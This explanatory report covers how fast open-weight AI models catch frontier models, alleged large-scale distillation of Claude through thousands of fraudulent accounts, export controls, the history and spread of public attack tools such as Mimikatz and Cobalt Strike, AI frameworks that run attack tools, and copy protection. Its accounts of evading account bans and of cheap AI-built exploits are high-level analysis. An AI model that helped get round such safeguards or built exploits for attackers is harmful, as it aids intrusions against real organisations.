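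Part of the discrepancy arises because observed lags are measured from the leader's release, which can come months after training ends. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If a leader waits four months to release a trained model and an open model matches it six months later, the actual lag is ten months, which is what the formula gives at 16-fold. The tenfold difference in spending also covers all of a company's computing, including serving customers, so a follower that concentrates on one model may face a smaller difference.

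The follower's budget can also grow during the wait. If it doubles every year, the denominator becomes ln(e) + ln(2), and the 15-month wait at sixfold shrinks to 11 months. But the formula leaves out the time needed for experiments and for the training run, which might take three months. It also assumes that the follower knows how to build the model once it can afford to.

### How methods spread

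Once developers know that something works, they can skip much of the search. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some with far less computing power.

Leading companies now publish less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new techniques were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Employees move in both directions, but richer companies have a hiring advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

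Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, partly because the leaders copy too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and OpenAI can read them. This is a good reason to doubt that followers will overtake the leaders by copying, but a weaker reason to expect the lag to grow, since a follower can stay a year behind just by learning last year's methods.

### What distillation adds

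Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one gives to each possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal enough for that. The term now loosely means training on another model's answers, which companies routinely do with their own models to make cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical traces such as internet addresses and request data. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic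 concluded that these developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

The replies mostly accept that distillation happens but dispute how much it matters. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably in the later stages of training. He still didn't think distillation was crucial to their results, and he called DeepSeek's share negligible.

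At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, though, DeepSeek would have received 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. A small dataset can therefore be useful for a narrow purpose, even if it would make little difference to a large model overall.

Measurements of distillation's benefit are patchy. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. The saving in computing also varied greatly from test to test. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for having several times less computing, but not ten times less. If it reduced a tenfold difference in computing to threefold, and the computing needed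 for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the formula would give a lag of seven months, close to the lags that testers observe.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is far from the main driver of Chinese AI progress. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures at tasks, and another model's answers can't replace most of that work. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters an unfamiliar subject and needs examples to start from. He adds that the strongest model's answers often aren't the best ones to train on.

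Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for tighter export controls, while Lambert builds open models that use synthetic data from other models. Training the same model with and without Claude's answers would be the decisive test, but neither side offers one.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking from them. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, though earlier Claude models could have.

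Whatever happened with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 is evidence that a developer can give a model exploit skills without copying them from another model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's extra training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in the company's own tests, although Z.ai was aiming more at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. If that account is complete, filters on closed models may slow the spread of hacking ability, but a well-equipped developer can train that ability directly.

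People also disagree about what counts as cheating. Lichtenberg (2026) described the case in Fortune as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai links the case to an American effort to keep access to frontier AI "aligned with America's own interests". Western companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American company that used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin the later training of its Inkling model. This was lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models' answers.

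### What could widen the gap?

The most obvious threat to followers is that leaders will outspend them by more. In the formula, halving s adds ln(2)/ln(e) years to the wait, which is nearly five months if costs fall sixfold a year and just under three if they fall 20-fold. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

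Export controls are meant to keep s low by denying Chinese developers the best chips. Developers can get around them by smuggling chips or renting remote access to computers abroad, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia hardware. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that on 16 November the American government issued rules restricting such remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rules' effect will depend on enforcement, since Chinese companies have been using chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

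Blocking distillation is harder. When Anthropic bans one account, a reseller can replace it with another, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Lambert thinks getting accounts is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, so he expects chip controls to be more effective. A company could keep its strongest model for its own use or for selected customers, but it would lose sales. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the strongest open models.

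Closed models could also speed up their makers' research. A company with a better model and more computers can automate more of its experiments, and it doesn't have to share what it learns. Its efficiency would then improve faster than its followers', so the gap could grow even if the ratio of their budgets stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this benefit was noticeable at most, but expected it to become important within a few years.

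### Why developers release weights, and why they might stop

How close open models are to the frontier depends on the best model that any developer is willing to release. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, the best open score on ExploitBench in August would have been Kimi K3's 32%.

Open models became central to Chinese AI after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese companies were behind and needed users. Free weights attract developers and let many hosting companies offer the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it.

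Open models have attracted customers. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai can earn money from the attention because it sells subscriptions and access to its hosted service. The Chinese state also has reasons to support open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes part of China's foothold to state subsidies and argues that America's technological lead should extend to open models.

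The same commercial reasoning can lead a company to stop releasing open models. Once a model is good enough to sell, releasing its weights lets competitors host it for less. By April 2026, Alibaba had shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, and later said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success. The Manhattan Institute says American companies withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation.

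Safety concerns can delay the release of an open model without preventing it. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights and sold access to the model through its own service in the meantime. Axios reported that Z.ai also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with strong hacking skills would probably make attacks considerably worse.

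Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. While the full model's weights were still pending, Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which built an exploit from known flaws for about $20 in Anthropic's tests. By mid-October, Epoch AI was counting the full model as open-weight too.

### Policy in late 2026

The US government restricts Chinese access to chips but has mostly not restricted the release of model weights. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain new models in the 30 days before release, if their developers agree. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August that the plan left out open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, added that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*).

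In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Axios had reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open models were missing from a White House list of 15 critical technologies.

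In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on audits and internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a government task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Even a mandatory American review would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model abroad, though it could discourage American firms from hosting it.

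China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while calling for human control over AI. According to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. The government could still order companies to keep their strongest models closed, but its public position gives them little reason to expect such an order.

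The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24, less than half that amount. As training becomes more efficient, models of a given ability will increasingly fall below a fixed threshold, although the European Commission can designate individual models as posing systemic risk.

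### Forecasts and what they assume

In an April essay, Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow little over the next two or three years, assuming that export controls keep working and Chinese chip production grows slowly. It considers the longer run much less certain, because China could eventually make enough chips of its own.

Cloutier and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis say the time open models take to catch up has halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 and 6 months to match two early models built for long, independent tasks. But there have been only three eras, and the team chose the tests for each partly by taste. An open model that matches the first model of an era may also still trail the best one available by then. The team still preferred Fable for their daily work even though Kimi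 K3 scored higher on their tests. A forecast that the halving will continue assumes that developers of open models can copy the next big advance as easily as the last.

In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. Kimi K3 is weak evidence against Amodei's estimate because it failed to build full exploits. GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence because it did build them, though the higher estimates of its lag fall within Amodei's range.

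A forecast also depends on how the gap is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. These are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace. After a sudden jump like Mythos Preview, a follower that was six months behind could need much longer than six months to catch up, or less if the jump is easy to copy.

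Under the catch-up formula, the leader has to outspend the follower by a factor of e to stay exactly one year ahead. At MIRI's expected rate, it would have to spend 20 times as much as the follower, about double the current ratio. At the sixfold rate, it would have to spend only six times as much. Leaders already exceed that margin, yet open models are less than a year behind on nearly every test.

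## Did better computer security make public attack tools fall out of use?

Better security has made some public attack tools much less useful, but attackers have kept using public tools. Mimikatz, a program that takes passwords from Windows computers, was still the most widely used tool of its kind among malware groups in 2020, five years after Microsoft introduced a strong defence against it. The clearest declines are in browser exploit kits and pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product. In both cases, some attackers appear to have switched to other methods.

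### Four tools and their users

In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which scanned the computers on a network for known weaknesses. Critics feared that it would help intruders more than administrators, because anyone could use it to scan someone else's network. Administrators used it to check their own systems, and other programmers wrote software to detect its scans. SATAN went out of date as its list of weaknesses aged, but newer scanners replaced it and scanning became routine.

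Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, automated the next step. It put exploits into a common format, so a user could pick one, aim it at a target and choose what to run if the exploit worked. Professional testers adopted it, and defenders could use it to check whether a fix had worked. Patrick Fussell, IBM's head of adversary simulation, calls Metasploit the universal language for thinking about how to build and launch an exploit in the company's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*.

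Well-funded attackers use Metasploit too. The Daily Swig (2020) reported that Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, had used it for two years to gain initial access to networks. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, said it appeals to attackers because, if the attempt fails, defenders find only the traces of a tool that anybody could have used.

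Mimikatz reads credentials from a Windows computer's memory, and an intruder can then use them to log in to other machines. Its author, Benjamin Delpy, made it open source after somebody stole his copy at a conference in Russia, according to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post defending the publication of such tools. Fussell says Mimikatz became a staple of state-backed intrusions almost immediately.

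Microsoft responded by changing Windows. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) credits Mimikatz with prompting first a protected mode for sensitive processes and then Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of the system. Credential Guard arrived with Windows 10 in 2015 but protects only computers that have it switched on, which may be one reason Mimikatz stayed so common.

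Cobalt Strike imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Testers use it to control machines remotely and see whether the defenders notice. It dates to 2012, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. It is a commercial product whose makers vetted their customers, but criminals and state-backed groups obtained pirated copies. *Misconceptions* claimed in 2019 that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked versions.

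By 2020, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were among the most common tools for directing infected computers. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control malware that year. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that 1,441 of them ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, together about a quarter of the total. Researchers scanning from outside can't always distinguish a criminal's server from a tester's, so these counts may include some lawful use.

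### Which public tools end up in malware?

Security researchers had argued about public attack tools for years with very little data. Litvak (2020) tried to provide some in *Advanced Pasta Threat* by mapping which groups had used which open-source tools.

Litvak compiled each project with many different settings, because the same source code can produce different machine code. *The OST map* describes how he searched a database of millions of malware samples for the resulting patterns. A match suggests that the malware's author reused the public code, even if the author changed the names and text inside it. The Daily Swig says he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129.

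The most widespread tools were memory injection libraries, which help malware run in a computer's memory without leaving an ordinary program file, and remote access tools, which let an intruder control the computer from elsewhere. Mimikatz dominated among tools for moving between computers. Users ranged from ordinary criminal gangs to state-backed groups.

Open-source programs for stealing stored credentials were much less popular. Litvak thought criminals preferred the products on underground forums, which had better features. He also found that attackers rarely used tools that required deep understanding to operate, even clearly powerful ones. Criminals therefore won't necessarily adopt a tool just because it is free.

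The least skilled groups copied code without understanding it and often left incriminating text in it. More capable criminals adapted public tools and built them into their own. The most sophisticated groups combined public code with private tools or, like Turla, used a public framework to hide who they were.

Litvak recommended that authors make their tools harder to use, or at least leave unusual values in the code so defenders could recognise it. Mimikatz already had such a marker, since the login tickets it forged lasted ten years by default. Reused code can also expose an attacker who has hidden everything else. Intezer searched for one popular memory injection library and found samples from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, that almost no security product had detected.

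The map is limited evidence of how much attackers use these tools. Litvak started from leading projects, so it provides little evidence about the many obscure ones, and it can include only malware that somebody had found and linked to a group. It shows whether a group used a tool, but not how often or with what result. Litvak writes that more and more attackers rely on open-source tools, but better detection could account for some of that increase, since every newly identified sample can add a link to the map.

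### Should researchers publish attack tools?

The dispute intensified in 2019, when Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant argued against releasing attack tools without restriction. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* quotes him as accepting that the tools help security, but he objected to putting them on the public internet.

Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at Mandiant, argues that free tools undercut defenders' long-standing efforts to make intrusions more expensive, because they save intruders the cost of developing their own. He says public tools also make attackers harder to identify, since many groups leave the same traces. In *Security community tools help intruders*, he adds that a public tool lets any criminal use a technique that would otherwise threaten only the chosen targets of a few elite groups.

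Defenders of publication reply that organisations fix weaknesses when somebody demonstrates them. *Misconceptions* argues that public tools let people test their own systems, and that attackers who use a well-known tool are easier to catch. Publication can also lead to defences against a whole type of attack, as it did with Mimikatz. Restricting access is unreliable. Criminals pirated Cobalt Strike, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency.

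The NSA leak supports both sides. *Misconceptions* points out that defenders learned to recognise the agency's tools and that organisations which installed the patches could prevent attacks such as WannaCry, the 2017 worm that used one of the leaked exploits. But the leak also gave criminals a better weapon against the many organisations that had not installed the patches, and WannaCry spread around the world as a result.

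A reply quoted by Miessler says that without public tools, advanced groups would create unknown ones for themselves. That is believable for a state agency, but a small gang may lack the money or skill to write a replacement. Litvak's results are consistent with both possibilities. Criminals had alternatives for stealing credentials, but public code supplied much of their memory injection and remote access. Litvak's map covers only what attackers used, so it can't show which of them would have given up without public tools.

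The best measurements address only the narrower question of whether publishing exploit code before a patch exists helps attackers. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* drew on scan and repair data from nearly 500 organisations, supplied by the vulnerability management company Kenna Security. When exploit code came before the patch, exploitation started an average of 98 days earlier, but organisations did not fix the flaws sooner and detection signatures did not arrive sooner.

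The previous volume found that attackers had a 47-day head start. According to Duo, attackers had the advantage in nine months of that 15-month study and defenders in the other six. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* warned that published code might only help antivirus companies notice attacks sooner. The later finding that signatures came no faster counts against this explanation.

Still, the 98 days are a difference between two groups of flaws, and the published exploits may not have caused it. Researchers may hurry to write exploits for flaws that attackers already want to use, in which case attacks on them would have started early anyway. Attacks can also start earlier without becoming more numerous. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in a study described below, cite research suggesting that untimely disclosure does not raise the volume of attacks.

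These data give researchers a good reason to hold back exploit code until a patch is available. They have little bearing on the argument about Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike, because intruders use those tools after breaking in, without needing an unpatched flaw. A fair test would compare similar techniques, some published with working tools and others only described. Bejtlich himself doubts that anyone can persuade researchers to keep their work private. He asks them to publish advice on detection and countermeasures with each new tool, which would address part of his complaint without restricting publication.

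### Do attackers need advanced tools?

Most attackers don't need the newest exploit. According to Duo, more than 17,000 software flaws received public identifiers in 2019, and attackers exploited 473 of them, less than 3%. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes this pattern to cost.

Their model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines. It starts with the number of machines that an exploit can still reach after time t:

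reachable machines = N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the total number of target machines, θ is the share vulnerable at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners patch or otherwise protect them. Suppose a million machines are vulnerable at first and owners protect 90% of them in six months. The exploit can then still reach 100,000 machines, and 10,000 after a year if the rate stays the same.

Writing a new exploit is expensive, while keeping an old one working costs very little. The attacker therefore does best to keep using the old exploit until its income falls so low that the extra income from a new one would cover the cost of developing it. The wait is longer if the new exploit is expensive, and shorter if it reaches many machines that the old one could not. A second exploit for the same version of the same program has little value, because it reaches the same machines.

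The researchers checked these predictions against the antivirus company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. They compared successive attacks on similar computers to see whether the later one used the same flaw. For about 800 days after an attack, a repeat against the same flaw was more likely than an attack on a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit. Attackers also favoured flaws that were easy to exploit reliably.

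In one exception to the prediction, attackers exploited two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. The researchers found that the second exploit's code was little more than a rearrangement of the first, with different variable names. This fits the theory well, because the second exploit took almost no work to make and so was worth adding even though it reached few new machines.

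The study doesn't prove that attackers choose to save effort. Allodi and colleagues note that a shortage of people who can write exploits could produce a similar pattern, though they think the busy underground market makes this less likely. The model explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Symantec's products could record only the attacks they recognised, so the data may miss some new exploits. The records end by 2013 and are weak evidence about groups that pick a few valuable targets.

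If Allodi and colleagues' model is right, faster patching may lead attackers to replace their exploits sooner rather than stop, as long as each new exploit still earns back its cost. AI could lower that cost, as GLM-5.3-Flash's $20 exploit suggests. In the model, an attacker who exploits anything available is the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing. Cheap AI-written exploits would move ordinary criminals closer to that case.

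### Why did browser exploit kits decline?

Exploit kits were criminal products that attacked people through their web browsers. A kit checked each visitor's browser and add-ons for known flaws and used a suitable exploit to install malware. Criminals could rent a kit and use it without knowing how the exploits worked. Kits were common in the early 2010s but much rarer by the end of the decade.

Exploit kits depended on people running old software, and automatic updates shortened the time in which an exploit could earn money. In the work-averse model, an exploit's lifetime earnings are inversely proportional to the update rate λ if the income per machine stays the same. If updates reach 90% of users in two weeks instead of six months, λ becomes 13 times as large and the exploit earns a thirteenth as much. A kit's developers would then need about 13 times as many new exploits each year to keep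 the same income.

Browser makers also restricted Flash, an add-on for video and games that contained many of the flaws the kits exploited, and Adobe ended support for it at the end of 2020. The kits had been in decline for several years by then, so the end of support can't have caused most of the decline, though the earlier restrictions could have contributed.

Arrests are a competing explanation. Angler, then the leading kit, disappeared in mid-2016, shortly after Russian police arrested members of a criminal group connected to it. Its customers had other kits available at first, but none held Angler's position for long. This suggests that the business had become harder as well as riskier. To separate the effect of better security from that of arrests, researchers would need to compare kit activity on automatically updated browsers with activity on older ones.

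Malware distributors could also reach victims in ways that don't require a browser flaw, such as email attachments and stolen passwords. The decline of exploit kits is therefore good evidence that defences can make a type of tool unprofitable, but much weaker evidence that the people who used the kits stopped attacking.

### What did the Cobalt Strike crackdown achieve?

Criminals used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike in damaging attacks. In 2021, attackers using one took over more than 80% of the computer systems of Ireland's Health Service Executive, leaving over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft says hackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the types of ransomware associated with those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

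In 2023, Microsoft worked with Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations. A US court order on 31 March let them disrupt the servers and domains that criminals used to run pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Police in several countries took similar action in July 2024. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that police flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, which took down 593 of them (86%).

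In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The company has an interest in showing that it controls its product, and it doesn't give the starting number or explain how it counted. It isn't clear whether the 80% refers to copies that appeared during a given period or to copies visible at one time.

This could make a large difference, because the partners also took servers down faster. Fortra says the average time from detection to takedown fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The number of servers running at any moment is

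running servers = new servers per week × average weeks each one lasts

If criminals set up 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks, 500 are running at any time. If takedowns shorten each server's life to one week, only 100 are running, an 80% fall, even though criminals set up as many as before. Shorter-lived servers would still help defenders, because criminals would have less time to use each one and would have to replace servers more often.

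An 80% fall in pirated copies of Cobalt Strike also doesn't mean 80% fewer attacks. Cobalt Strike ran on about 14% of the malware control servers that Recorded Future found in 2020. If that share still held when the crackdown began, removing 80% of Cobalt Strike servers would have reduced the total number of control servers by only about 11%, even if nobody switched to another tool.

Some attackers appear to have switched tools. *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reported that attackers were replacing popular testing tools with less familiar ones. It described growing criminal use of Havoc, a free and open-source framework that lets intruders control machines after a break-in, and said that 12% of all attacks involved tools originally made for testers.

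BI.ZONE attributes the change to Havoc being harder to detect, rather than to a shortage of pirated Cobalt Strike. Both reasons could apply, since a crackdown and better detection each make a familiar tool less attractive. The report shows that attackers were replacing Cobalt Strike with Havoc in 2024, but not how much of Fortra's 80% figure this could explain. It doesn't follow individual groups, and the attacks it covers may differ from the ones that Fortra and Microsoft track.

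The crackdown worked partly because Cobalt Strike has an owner that can go to court over unauthorised copies. Havoc's developers give their program away, so a court can't treat an ordinary download as piracy, though police can still seize servers that criminals use to run it. For open-source tools, acting against criminal servers and improving detection are more realistic than trying to remove every copy.

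### Frameworks that let AI models run attack tools

HexStrike AI and Villager, two open-source frameworks that attracted attention in 2025, connect language models to existing tools for attack and security testing. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the model selects a tool and uses the results to select the next step. Much of what these frameworks can do comes from older public programs that attackers and testers already had.

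Such a framework could remove an obstacle that Litvak identified. He found that attackers avoided powerful tools that were hard to understand, so he advised authors to make their tools more complicated. That advice works much less well if a model can read the instructions and run the tool for the attacker. Fussell similarly argues that a published technique used to require careful reading, a test set-up and a lot of practice, which gave defenders time. He thinks AI is now shortening that delay.

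Early alarm about HexStrike AI relied heavily on forum posts by people who claimed to be using it against newly announced flaws. Such posts show interest, but the posters may exaggerate to impress others or sell something. For Villager, commentators pointed to downloads, but these include downloads by testers, researchers and curious people, and one person or automated system can download a package many times. Neither forum posts nor downloads are a substitute for a count of intrusions in which investigators found that an attacker had used the tool.

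Such intrusions may also be hard to identify. Litvak found public tools by looking for their code inside malware. But an AI framework can run entirely on the attacker's own computer and leave only traces of the tools it operates. An investigator might find Mimikatz on a victim's network with no sign of whether a person or a model chose to run it. Logs or files from the attacker's server would be better evidence, but investigators rarely get them. Confirmed cases will therefore tend to undercount these intrusions. Download figures are likely to overstate criminal use.

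AI may also change what researchers are willing to publish. Fussell expects more advanced work to move into private groups because models can train on public articles and code. He sees early signs of this in conference talks where speakers describe a technique without releasing all the code. Public attack tools could then fall behind the best private ones but remain widely used, because the work-averse study suggests that most mass attackers are content with old exploits as long as those exploits make money.

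## Did stronger copy protection reduce copying and the tools for it?

Stronger copy protection has delayed copying more often than it has prevented it. Programmers have broken the main locks on DVDs, Blu-ray discs and PC games, although a lock on a game can pay for itself even if it lasts only a few weeks. Music piracy declined after record companies stopped locking their downloads, and cheap streaming probably did more to reduce it than any lock had.

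### The customer has to hold the key

Encryption normally protects a message that the sender and recipient both want to keep from outsiders, who don't have the key. Copy protection is different because the seller distrusts the recipient. A film studio can encrypt a disc, but the customer's player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the player must contain the key or some way to obtain it. The customer owns the player and can study it for as long as she likes.

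Designers respond by hiding the key and making the player's software hard to analyse, which can slow an expert down considerably. But even if nobody finds the key, somebody can record the film on its way to the screen. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy programmes from a cable or satellite subscription.

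### How one copy can supply everyone

Peter Biddle and his three co-authors worked at Microsoft but wrote that the opinions were their own. They used "darknet" to mean all the networks and techniques people use to share copied material, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. They started by assuming that some users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, that people will copy a work if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people to each other.

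The first assumption implies that every popular work will leak, either because an expert breaks its copy protection or because somebody gets a copy before the publisher protects it. The other two imply that the leaked copy will spread. Most people who want a free copy therefore never have to break the protection themselves, because they can look for an unprotected copy.

A simple calculation shows how strong a lock would have to be. If N customers buy a film and each has a small, independent chance p of unlocking and sharing it, the chance of at least one leak is

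P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Making a lock harder to break does little to prevent a leak until almost nobody can break it. If a film had a million customers, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking and sharing it, a leak would be practically certain. If a better lock reduced each customer's chance to one in a million, the chance of a leak would still be 63%. It would fall below 10% only at about one in 10 million. Real customers' chances aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because experts share what they learn, but the general pattern holds.

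People who break copy protection can share the tool they used or the unlocked copy. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by unlocking one player also works on the others, which good design can avoid. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, summed up their paper as "break once, infringe anywhere". The second phrase applies even if the method works on only one machine, because the unlocked film will play on any other. Better design can therefore make circumvention tools rare without making copies rare.

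The effect of a leak also depends on how easily people can find it. According to the paper, sharing requires a source of new copies, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a way to search for them and somewhere to store them. Copy protection targets only the source. Lawsuits had more success against search. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, let users copy songs directly from each other's computers but kept a central index of the songs. A court ordered it to remove copyrighted material, and the number of users fell as the index shrank.

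Biddle and colleagues conclude that weak copy protection is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, but that even sophisticated protection fails if everyone can find and download a copy instantly.

The argument is weaker where the shared copy is a poor substitute for the bought one. The paper partly accepts this, saying that people had to be very determined or very sensitive to price to download a film they could rent for a few dollars. The argument also applies only to works that can be copied whole. A game that runs partly on its publisher's servers can't leak in the same way, because no customer ever has all of it.

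### Repairing a broken lock

DVDs were encrypted with the Content Scramble System, which relied on secret keys stored in every player. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. The film companies could not repair the scheme, because any replacement would have left millions of existing players unable to play new discs. American law prohibited such tools, but the code spread through websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts.

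Biddle and colleagues write that DVDs still succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations, while DivX, a rival rental disc with tighter restrictions, failed on most or all of the things customers cared about, such as price and convenience. They add that programmers broke the DVD's copy protection very soon after better compression and cheaper storage made it practical to share films. The protection may have lasted until then mainly because few people had much reason to break it.

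The designers of AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, expected that someone would break it. Players have different sets of keys, and each disc carries data that approved players combine with their keys to decrypt it. If pirates publish one player's keys, the licensing body can exclude that player from the data on future discs, and the player's owner then needs an update to play those discs. The published keys still open discs already on sale, because the data on them can't be changed. Revocation forces pirates to keep finding new keys, but it doesn't remove the copies they have already made.

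Satellite television companies were in a stronger position because their customers needed their signal every day. DirecTV's receivers used a smart card, a plastic card with a tiny computer inside, to control which channels a customer could watch. Pirates sold altered cards that gave free access. In an undercover operation that ended in June 1999, American agents sold 3,577 of these cards, which the Department of Justice said sold for about $325 to $425 each on the black market. The next month, DirecTV sent a signal that disabled all the pirated cards sold through the government's website.

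DirecTV carried out its best-known attack on pirates' cards on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* says the company disabled the cards with code hidden in its broadcast. The Register (2001) reported that DirecTV had been able to launch the attack since November but had waited. The Los Angeles Business Journal says the attack disabled "hundreds of thousands" of cards. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* gives an estimate of 100,000 and says the attack removed 98% of the hackers' ability to steal the signal, but names no source for either figure.

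Repairs soon followed, with dozens of websites selling workarounds, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. A DirecTV representative called such countermeasures "a short-term solution". The company later mailed replacement cards to more than 10 million customers. These were the fourth generation of cards since 1994, according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*.

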